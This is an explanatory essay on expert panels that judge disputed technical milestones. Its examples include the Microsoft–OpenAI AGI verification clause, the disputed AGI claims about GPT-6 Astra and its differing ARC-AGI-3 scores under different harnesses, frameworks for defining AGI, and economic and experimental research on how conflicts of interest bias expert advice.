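# Expert panels that rule on disputed technical milestones when the parties have a stake in the answer

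## What a milestone panel decides and who gains from the answer

A milestone panel is a group of experts who decide whether someone has reached a milestone, meaning a stated technical achievement that triggers a payment, a legal duty, or a requirement that a company put a safety measure in place. Many contracts contain milestones and need no panel. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives the example of buyers of biotech companies, who often owe part of the price only if the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date. Anyone can look up whether the regulator has done so. Nobody can look up whether an AI system has general intelligence, or whether a model has become dangerous enough to trigger its maker's own safety rules. Someone has to judge, and the people best able to do so often have money or a career at stake in the answer.

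The claimant is the company or person who says they have reached the milestone, or who is accountable if they have. A company announcing a breakthrough wants a yes, while a company whose model may have crossed a danger threshold has reasons to hope for a no, since a yes would bring delay and expense. OpenAI was in both positions in September 2026, when it made both kinds of judgment about its own model, GPT-6 Astra. Its president suggested that the model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company had also placed Astra at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework and had slowed the release to do more testing.

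Anyone who gains or loses by a panel's answer is an interested party. This includes the claimant, its investors and its rivals, and can include panel members. A panel member has a conflict of interest when a financial, professional or personal stake could sway their judgment, whether or not it does. A professor who owns shares in the claimant has a conflict of interest even if she would vote against her own financial interest, because outsiders cannot check what influenced her vote. Saying that she has a conflict describes her position and does not accuse her of anything.

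### Advising, assessing and ruling

People use the phrase "expert panel" for quite different jobs. Three long-standing institutions show the range.

At the World Health Organization (WHO), the Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, after hearing advice from experts. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, give the Director-General the power to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". Before deciding, the Director-General convenes an emergency committee and picks its members, mostly from a standing roster of experts. At least one member should be a nominee of the country where the outbreak arose. The committee receives the information that WHO has gathered, and the affected country may present its own case. The committee then advises on whether the outbreak amounts to an international emergency and which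 temporary measures countries should take.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988 by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, assesses a whole body of research. Its members are governments, which nominate scientists and elect a bureau that chooses authors from among the nominees. The authors do no new research for the IPCC. They review the published literature and thousands of reviewers' comments, then write long reports on what researchers know and how confident one should be in it. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A finding need not be a yes or a no, and no payment depends on it. The United Nations now has a similar body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose *Panel Members* page lists 40 people. The Secretary-General called the panel "fully independent", but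 CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* reports that the names he put forward included a senior research director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory.

Misconduct boards decide whether a named researcher fabricated, falsified or plagiarized a specific piece of work. In the United States, the researcher's own university usually investigates first, while Sweden has had a national board since 2020. The Swedish government appoints the board's members, and the chair must be a serving or former judge. Universities must refer any suspected case to the board, which issues a written decision on whether the person committed misconduct. The researcher can appeal a finding of guilt to an administrative court, and the employer decides any penalty.

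Like a misconduct board, a milestone panel rules on a single case with one claimant, and its decision has consequences. But its evidence is closer to the IPCC's, because the facts are technical and often at the edge of what anyone knows how to measure. The five outside experts who accepted an OpenAI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory in November 2026 had a similar job, though they had a proof to check. A company that declares it has achieved general intelligence has nothing so definite to submit. For six months, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which a panel would have had to rule on such a declaration.

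### The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that can match or surpass people across intellectual tasks. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with AGI as its goal. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) describes how the company's wording changed from then on. In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At that point the definition described a mission, and no money depended on it.

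In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied computing power, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as its preferred commercial partner. The prefix mattered because, according to Reuters, OpenAI insisted that exclusive rights to the technology would return to it once it achieved AGI. Reuters thought this was probably an easy concession for Microsoft at the time, when AGI looked remote. Willison objects that two companies cannot sensibly sign an agreement that depends on AGI without a more concrete definition than the Charter's sentence.

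Someone also had to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and for years only OpenAI could, as Nolan (2025) explained in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early, based on one impressive model, and so end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights.

The companies had a more concrete definition, which neither had published. In December 2024 the technology news outlet The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, and Willison quotes TechCrunch's summary of the story. Under the companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion.

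If the report is right, the test protected Microsoft well, because its rights could lapse only once OpenAI's systems were able to earn the early investors everything the company had promised them. The test also departed from the Charter. A narrow but hugely profitable product could pass, while a system that outperformed people at most work could fail if OpenAI sold it cheaply. The reported wording concerned the ability to generate profits, which has to be forecast. A claimant could forecast optimistically, which may be why Microsoft could still fear an early declaration in 2025 even though the test was financial.

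The two companies added the milestone panel in October 2025, when they rewrote their agreement so that OpenAI could restructure as a public benefit corporation. Microsoft ended up with a stake of roughly 27 percent, which OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion. Under the new terms OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Nolan called this a win for Microsoft, and on the question of who judges, it plainly was. OpenAI kept one advantage, since nothing in the published terms let Microsoft bring the question to the panel itself, so the panel would meet when OpenAI expected to win.

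Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on the answer. They would last through 2032 and cover models that came after AGI. The terms that still depended on the answer appear below. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and OpenAI's API is the interface through which other companies' software calls its models.

| | Gain if the panel said yes | Gain if the panel said no |
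|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The revenue share it owed Microsoft would end. So would Microsoft's exclusive rights, Azure's exclusive hold on the API, and Microsoft's access to research methods. | Limits would stay on any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology. |
| **Microsoft** | Those limits would lapse. It would own 27 percent of a company with a verified claim to AGI. | The revenue share and exclusivity would continue. So would access to research methods, until 2030 at the latest. |

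The largest sum at stake is the revenue share, which Reuters put at about 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Reuters noted that losing the obligation would make a big difference to a company preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies said payments would be spread over a longer period, so a yes from the panel might not have stopped them at once. Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI slightly reduced its interest in a no. For every dollar of revenue share that ended, Microsoft would have lost a dollar of income and gained a claim on roughly 27 cents as a shareholder, so it would still have been much better off with a no.

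The published terms, which summarise a non-public contract, also contain more than one trigger. The revenue share was to last until the panel "verifies" AGI. Microsoft's exclusivity was to last "until" AGI, but the terms don't specify who decides when that is. The limits on Microsoft's own work, set as computing power thresholds, applied before AGI "being declared". Under that wording, a declaration by OpenAI might have lifted the limits even if the panel then rejected it. The full contract may well settle these points, which a panel would have needed settled before it met.

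*Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, from the technology site The Decoder, reported that the two companies would appoint the panel themselves and had not said who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. A joint podcast showed that their chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, did not agree on a definition or a timeline. The term now decided where a fifth of OpenAI's revenue went, yet The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* recalled that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" only that August.

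On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a large new funding round, with up to $50 billion from Amazon, a competitor of Microsoft in cloud computing. The same day OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that the deal between the two companies stood. The statement included one line on the milestone, "AGI definition and processes are unchanged," but did not give the definition.

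Amazon's investment in OpenAI also came with a milestone. According to filings described in GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, Amazon must put in its remaining $35 billion within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the companies blacked out the definition of that event. The Information reported, according to Reuters, that the money could depend on a stock market listing or on AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer signing deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a signal that AGI was not the hidden trigger, but the statement would also be consistent with a clause that pays out on AGI. Because the definition is blacked out, outsiders cannot tell what the milestone is or who decides whether OpenAI has reached it.

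Two months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced amended terms that removed the Microsoft milestone. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and it stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and the news story *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* both read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the clause, and OpenAI's president confirmed that reading in September.

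There is no public sign that the panel was ever formed. Neither company named a member or a chair, in October or in the two later announcements. Neither published a charter setting out the panel's question, membership and powers, and nobody reported a meeting. The companies may have agreed on names privately. The arrangement lasted 181 days, and OpenAI made no formal declaration in that time, so the panel never had a case. Reuters quoted Altman as saying "we built AGI" on a podcast late in 2025, but nobody seems to have treated the remark as the declaration that would start the process. The published terms did not indicate what would count as one.

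Microsoft and OpenAI said they wanted certainty and greater predictability, but their reasons for preferring a date and a cap to a panel can only be inferred. Shortly before the change, Reuters had compared their arrangement with catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster. Vague terms in such bonds once led to a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, and issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a given place. Microsoft and OpenAI went further and removed the trigger. OpenAI gave up the chance of an early end to its payments in exchange for the cap and the freedom to sell through any cloud provider. Their decision is some evidence against such panels, since they had the most at stake and had designed this one themselves. The evidence is weak, though, because both companies also wanted other things from the new deal and they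 never tried the panel.

### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the amended terms. At the press briefing its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back might date the arrival of AGI to about this model, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger behind it and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reprinting an account from The New Stack). Five months earlier, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel and put billions of dollars in play, but by September it would have had no contractual effect.

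Brockman was no more exact in a longer conversation recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all." He said the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself, or the next one.

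A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia also has a stake in the answer, as a major partner of OpenAI and its preferred supplier of computing hardware. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

People with less to gain were more cautious. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test Astra had scored very highly on, called the result meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that statement and the views of two Australian researchers. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought the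 question had no answer yet, because nobody had a stable enough definition to judge Astra against. The newsletter Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI's launch materials gave no score for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval is the closest OpenAI comes to measuring what its Charter describes. The omission proves nothing about the model, but a panel with the power to demand evidence could have asked for the score.

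No panel was in place to rule on Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, and he left it to Astra's users to decide whether the model qualified. The US government's review of new models before release was voluntary, and the government said it had no power to clear them, while Europe had no check before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses research and does not rule on a company's product. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Five weeks after the launch, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* was still reporting a dispute over whether Astra's record scores reflected general intelligence or heavy tuning of the prompts.

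## Turning a disputed milestone into a question that can be answered

Suppose the panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025 had met in September 2026 to rule on whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Its members could have agreed on every fact about the model, from its test scores to its price, and still have split on the answer, because the published terms gave no test for AGI. They would first have had to choose a definition, in effect writing a term of the contract after both sides had signed it, and that choice would have largely decided the verdict.

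Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites a 2007 collection of more than seventy definitions of intelligence. He or she argues that more evidence about AI systems will not by itself end the dispute over AGI, because the rival definitions count different things.

### Three definitions and GPT-6 Astra

The Charter's definition calls for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most work of economic value. To apply that to Astra, a panel would have to decide whether "most" means most jobs, most tasks or most wages, whether the humans are average workers or good ones, and how much supervision a highly autonomous system may have. It would then need results from real work, and OpenAI had published few. Those results included no GDPval score and left the Charter's question open, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026)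 pointed out. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that Astra did better than the model it replaced on long pieces of knowledge work, but worse by about the same margin on tasks weighted by economic value. On this evidence, a panel could only have ruled that Astra had not yet been shown to meet the definition.

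The reported profit test, with its figure of about $100 billion, would have given the panel a different question, because it counts what OpenAI's systems could earn. OpenAI could have submitted a sales forecast and Microsoft a lower one, and the panel would have had to choose between two sets of business assumptions. It might have ruled yes without looking at what Astra can do. If the test counted only money already earned, the panel would have quickly ruled no, because Astra had earned almost nothing by launch day.

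The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and it scores systems against that definition. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra's best score was 99.9%, and in one run it needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The foundation did not call this AGI because, it said, the games have fixed rules and definite endings and the real world does not. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, likewise did not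 accept the result as proof of AGI, though he called it impressive. He expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks.

So in one week the same model was judged unproven under the Charter, got a "no" or a "maybe" on the profit figure, and scored close to perfect on ARC Prize's test. The last result looks cleaner only because it comes from an operational definition, which specifies the test, the conditions and the result that settle the question. "Any skill a human can" is as hard to check as "most economically valuable work", and a panel given only those words would still face the original dispute. A panel told to answer yes if a model scores 95% on ARC-AGI-3 could finish in an afternoon, but it would be ruling on something much narrower than general intelligence.

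Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and, as AGI Society recounts, would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. A panel could apply this standard if someone had also defined success at each task.

### Two scores for one model

Even when a test is named, the result can depend on how it is run. ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, which are the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", and that run cost less. The adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations.

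OpenAI had argued for something like the adapter five weeks before the launch. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it blamed the official harness for the 7.8% score of GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its products and recommended that anyone comparing models do the same. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By the time Astra came out, ARC Prize was reporting both results.

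The number that should count depends on the claim. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That is sensible if the milestone concerns the model alone, or if a panel has to compare rival companies. OpenAI's setup is closer to what its customers use, and it better fits the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous systems", since a model with its memory software is a system in any ordinary sense. But if a charter allows systems, it has to limit how much software a claimant may add. ARC Prize also looked at Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

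Newer models still score differently depending on the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness. The ranking of the companies depends on which harness's scores are compared, but ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model and does not show which harness produced it.

| Model | Standard harness | Figure on ARC Prize's results page |
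|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |

If a contract rewarded the first company to lead on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI and Anthropic could both claim the money in November, each citing an accurate figure.

Smaller choices can decide the answer when a score is near the pass mark. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9% at the "high" reasoning setting and between 96.7% and 98.6% at the other five, so with a pass mark of 99% it would have passed at only one setting. Under ARC Prize's testing policy each figure comes from a single run, so it is unclear how much of the difference is luck. The same policy caps a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in the foundation's published table cost more than $17,000. The answer also depends on which people Astra is compared with. The baseline comes from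 people who finished a level, whereas OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games. Astra played the private games, which are easier, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but its failing score of 62.7% may already be better than most people would manage.

OpenAI also gave three different figures of its own, 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live announcement, according to TNW, and 99.9% in the text of *GPT-6 Astra*. To settle which number counts, a panel's charter has to specify the version of the test and of the model, the harness, the reasoning setting, the number of runs and how to combine their results, the spending limit, the human comparison group, and the pass mark. It should also assign someone other than the claimant to run the test and record the score.

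### A checklist for definitions

Writing all of that down means choosing a definition, and some definitions are much better suited to a panel than others. In June 2026 Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, published a framework for comparing them. It assesses how well independent, competent people could use a definition to decide whether a system qualifies, even when interested parties want to distort the result. On the first five of the framework's six components, a user grades the definition high, partial or low and writes down the reason. There is no total, because it would hide the disagreements that the grades reveal.

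The first component is whether the definition can be tested. A definition that no system could fail gets a low grade. The Charter's definition gets a partial grade because researchers could measure it in principle, but nobody has specified its boundaries. The second component is generality. A good definition requires success across different domains, fixed before anyone sees the results. "Better than people at many tasks" gets a low grade because the claimant can pick the tasks.

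The third component is autonomy. A definition may require a system to set its own goals or accept that responding to prompts is enough, but it gets a low grade if it doesn't say which, because judges would not know which evidence to admit. The fourth is the standard of comparison. "Better than a human" could mean better than the median adult, the well-educated adult, the specialist or the whole of humanity, and these are four different thresholds. The fifth is stability, which means that whoever keeps the rule should record every change and apply changes only to later results. ARC Prize gets a partial grade because it was open about replacing its first test with a harder one, but scores on the two tests no longer meant the same thing.

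The sixth component is an ungraded audit in which the user records who wrote the definition, who gains from its verdicts, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it. Aguilera Briones warns against treating such gains as proof of bad faith or of a false definition.

As an example, Aguilera Briones tested a claim common between 2023 and 2025, that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under definitions that count performance on chosen tasks. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which grades systems by depth and breadth, put the same systems at "emerging", its first level. They fell short of a definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires parity with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, because they were very weak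 in areas such as storing long-term memories. They also did badly on ARC Prize's puzzles. The claim could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and people who reject any single definition would not answer. Because the claim and Hendrycks's definition both refer to a well-educated adult, the claim gains some of the authority of that strict standard without meeting it.

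Part of this is already out of date. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize now lists GPT-6 at 95%. Aguilera Briones tied every verdict to sources from 2024 and 2025, so newer scores change the verdicts without undermining the method. The conclusion that a claim of AGI can't be judged true or false without a definition also still holds.

Aguilera Briones chose and graded the framework's definitions, designed the demonstration, and declares a professional interest in institutions adopting the work, which is part of a wider research programme on countries' control over the AI they use. This invites the objection that a framework concerned with authors' interests fails its own audit. Aguilera Briones replies that an author's stake in a tool being used is different from a company's stake in its model passing, and that the audit rewards rules others can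 inspect and contest, whoever wrote them. The reply is mostly convincing, although someone with such a programme still has a reason to find that disputes need this kind of tool.

For a panel, a bigger weakness is that nobody has tested whether two people using the framework would give the same grades, as Aguilera Briones concedes. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived could also object that some of the definitions are so strict that no useful system could meet them soon. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for choosing a looser definition, and wants people to make it openly. The framework doesn't specify which definition to use, so a panel that adopted it would still need someone to tell it which one applies.

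### A threshold that depends on expectations

The framework is for verdicts. Aguilera Briones notes that a rule for triggering precautions can reasonably accept more false alarms, because a late warning may do far more harm than an unnecessary one. Safety policies at AI companies contain rules of this kind. The policy of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a threshold for AI speeding up AI progress that applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. In a November 2026 amendment to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. Days earlier, however, the outside evaluator METR had estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had already about doubled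 in pace.

The word "expected" has a clear advantage, because a company that waits until it can see the speed-up will introduce its safeguards after the danger has begun. But in a dispute before a panel, the evidence needed would depend on whose expectation counts. If the question is whether Anthropic expects a speed-up, the panel needs the company's internal forecasts, its budgets and what its leaders told the board. It could answer much as a court decides what a defendant knew, and an honest but foolish forecast of a speed-up would be enough for a yes. If the question is whether a well-informed person *should* expect a speed-up, the panel needs the trend so far, measurements of how much AI helps researchers, and forecasts from outsiders with a record of being right.

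On either reading, only events after the ruling can prove the expectation wrong, and only if the rule includes a date. The rule also needs a size, a baseline and a probability. For example, a panel could answer whether there is at least a one-in-four chance that, within twelve months, models will improve on a named measure at twice their average pace in 2024 and 2025. These numbers are only illustrative, but with specific numbers, anyone could check the forecast a year later.

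The risk from a vague "expected" also depends on what the forecast triggers. Under the reported profit test, a generous forecast would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. Anthropic's forecast brings duties on Anthropic, so the greater worry is that the company will keep concluding it does not yet expect the speed-up. An overly generous forecast is still a concern, because Anthropic made its statement in a document for investors, who may welcome faster progress. In a governance audit of these policies, Aguilera Briones found that Anthropic and OpenAI each certify for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy adds risk reports, a public log of changes and a stated ambition of independent outside review.

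### A bet with its rules written in advance

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, by the end of 2029. People had argued for half a century about what passing would mean, so Kapor and Kurzweil wrote judging rules at the start. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seemed, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the three people. A committee of three runs the test. Kapor and Kurzweil, or their stand-ins, are two of its members and choose the third together.

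These rules do not establish whether a machine that passes is intelligent. Kapor could lose the bet and still believe that machines cannot think, but he could not object in 2029 that two hours was too short. The rules leave one large gap, because the committee picks the judges, and someone practised at spotting machines is much harder to fool than a member of the public.

### Who writes the question and who may change it

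Kapor and Kurzweil wanted opposite answers, and they drafted the rules together when neither could tell which details would help him. Where possible, a panel's question should be drafted the same way. A claimant drafting alone will be tempted to write a test it can pass or, for a safety threshold, one it will not trip. Two companies can draft a contract's milestone together, but the people a safety threshold protects take no part in drafting it, so a regulator or another public body should help draft it. Outside experts should also check the wording before anyone adopts it, since even a correct result can answer too small a question, as the first Yang–Mills theorem of autumn 2026 did. The panel's members can point out ambiguities, but they should not draft the question once they have seen the evidence.

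The wording of the question should be final before the claimant runs the deciding test. OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness, for example, had merit, but the company made it after seeing a low score. Under a rule that new test conditions apply only to later claims, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would have stayed at 7.8%, and the adapter could have been allowed for Astra in September.

A question frozen for years can also become outdated. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and within six months a model had almost a full score on it. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027, built around tasks that need new ideas. But a contract that referred to "the current ARC-AGI test" would let ARC Prize change the milestone by releasing a new test. ARC Prize also reserves the right to change its criteria for selecting models at any time, with input from its board and a panel of academics,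 which is reasonable for a research organisation but would be a poor basis for a payment.

A charter should name the exact version of the test and set out how to replace it. Both sides, or a neutral body, would have to approve each change, publish the reasons and apply the change only to claims made afterwards. For a while the panel could run the old and new tests side by side, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses, so that everyone can see how the change affected scores. The charter should also name a substitute test in case the questions leak. ARC Prize accepts that its semi-private games may leak over time, because testing a company's model means sending the games to outside servers.

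## How financial and professional interests change expert judgments

Even when a charter fixes the test, the harness and the pass mark, panel members can still have to judge matters such as whether a claimant followed the rules or whether a forecast is reasonable. A member with a stake in the answer may consistently favor one side, perhaps without noticing. Economists have worked out how much others can still learn from a biased expert, and medical researchers have counted how often experts with industry ties give the answer that favors the company.

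### What a biased adviser can credibly report

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the basic model. An adviser knows a fact that a decision-maker needs, and the decision-maker cannot check what the adviser reports. In the simplest version, the fact is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a milestone, it could be how close a system is to meeting the definition. The decision-maker wants the decision to equal that number, and the adviser wants it to be higher by an amount b, perhaps because she owns shares in the company claiming the milestone. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual decision and the one they wanted, and both know b.

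Suppose the adviser's bias, b, is 0.05 and the decision-maker believes exact figures. An adviser who saw 0.40 would report 0.45. The decision-maker would learn to subtract 0.05, the adviser would add more, and exact figures would become uninformative. Rough categories can still be informative, because the adviser can exaggerate only by reporting a higher category, which may raise the decision-maker's estimate more than she wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that she reports only which of several intervals contains the number, and the decision-maker picks the middle of that interval.

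The size of b limits how many intervals there can be. When the number is on the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between reporting one or the other. The decision she wants, the boundary plus b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length a, then N intervals have a total length of Na + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since a must be above zero, N intervals are possible only when 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

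With b = 1/20, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the adviser has at most three believable messages. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133. The next is 0.2 longer and ends at about 0.467, and the last runs up to 1. Depending on the message, the decision-maker chooses 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. The average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 without an adviser. But the adviser is fairly precise about low numbers and vague about high ones, so the decision-maker learns more when the adviser reports something she would rather not. With b at 1/4 or more, even two intervals don't fit and her advice is worthless.

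A milestone panel usually answers yes or no, so a small bias changes an expert's answer only in close cases. If the truth is a number from 0 to 1 and yes is correct above 0.5, an expert biased towards yes by 0.05 will say yes from 0.45 upwards. Her answer is wrong only when the truth lies between 0.45 and 0.5, which is one case in twenty if every number is equally likely. Disputed milestones are probably close to the threshold, though, so bias is likely to matter more often there.

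### Adding a second adviser

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, extended the model to two advisers who both know the number and speak one after the other in public. If both want the decision shifted the same way, the decision-maker does best to ask only the less biased one. In an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, the decision-maker's average squared error is 0.0083 with the less biased adviser alone, and 0.0247 in the best outcome they found where both advisers' messages mattered. The error is larger with two advisers because the first has to think about how the second will respond, and so reveals less.

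Advisers with opposing biases can reveal much more. Suppose the first wants a decision below the truth and the second wants one 0.05 above it. Everyone expects the decision-maker to follow the first adviser unless the second names a number at least 0.10 higher, and then to follow the second. If the truth is 0.60 and the first adviser reports it, the second can accept 0.60 or force 0.70. Both are 0.05 away from the 0.65 she wants, so she has no reason to object. If he reports 0.57 instead, she can force 0.67, which is better for her and worse for him than 0.60, so he reports the truth. The decision-maker therefore learns the exact number whenever it is below 0.90. Above that, the second adviser cannot name a number 0.10 higher, because the scale ends at 1, and the decision-maker learns only that the number is high.

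This requires both advisers to know the truth, the second to hear the first, and everyone to know which way and how far each adviser leans. At least one adviser must also be moderate. An extremist, meaning an adviser whose bias is 1/2 or more, reveals nothing alone. Two extremists together also reveal nothing, and adding a second adviser doesn't help if the last to speak is an extremist. If Microsoft and OpenAI had each sent someone who would argue its side whatever the evidence, the panel would have learned nothing from them, despite their opposite biases.

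Some of what technical panel members say can be checked, which gives the panels an advantage over the decision-maker in these theoretical models. For example, a mathematician who finds a gap in a proof can point to the line where it occurs. The theory still applies to claims that can't be checked, such as an opinion that a model's errors are minor or that a test is close enough to real work.

### When advisers disclose their interests

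In Crawford and Sobel's model, the decision-maker knows exactly how biased the adviser is, as if the adviser had disclosed it perfectly. Real people have to guess how much to discount the advice, and may guess badly. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported an experiment in which disclosure left the people receiving advice worse off. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

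The experimenters randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. The advisers closely examined six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, and wrote down a suggested value for each. The estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds, read a suggestion, and guessed the jar's value. All estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In half of the cases where the adviser earned more for a guess that was too high, the estimator also saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

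| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

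Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest more than doubled their exaggeration. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but the extra discount was less than $2.50, while the advisers' suggestions rose by $4. Cain and colleagues had predicted this because advisers may exaggerate more when they expect people to discount their advice, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

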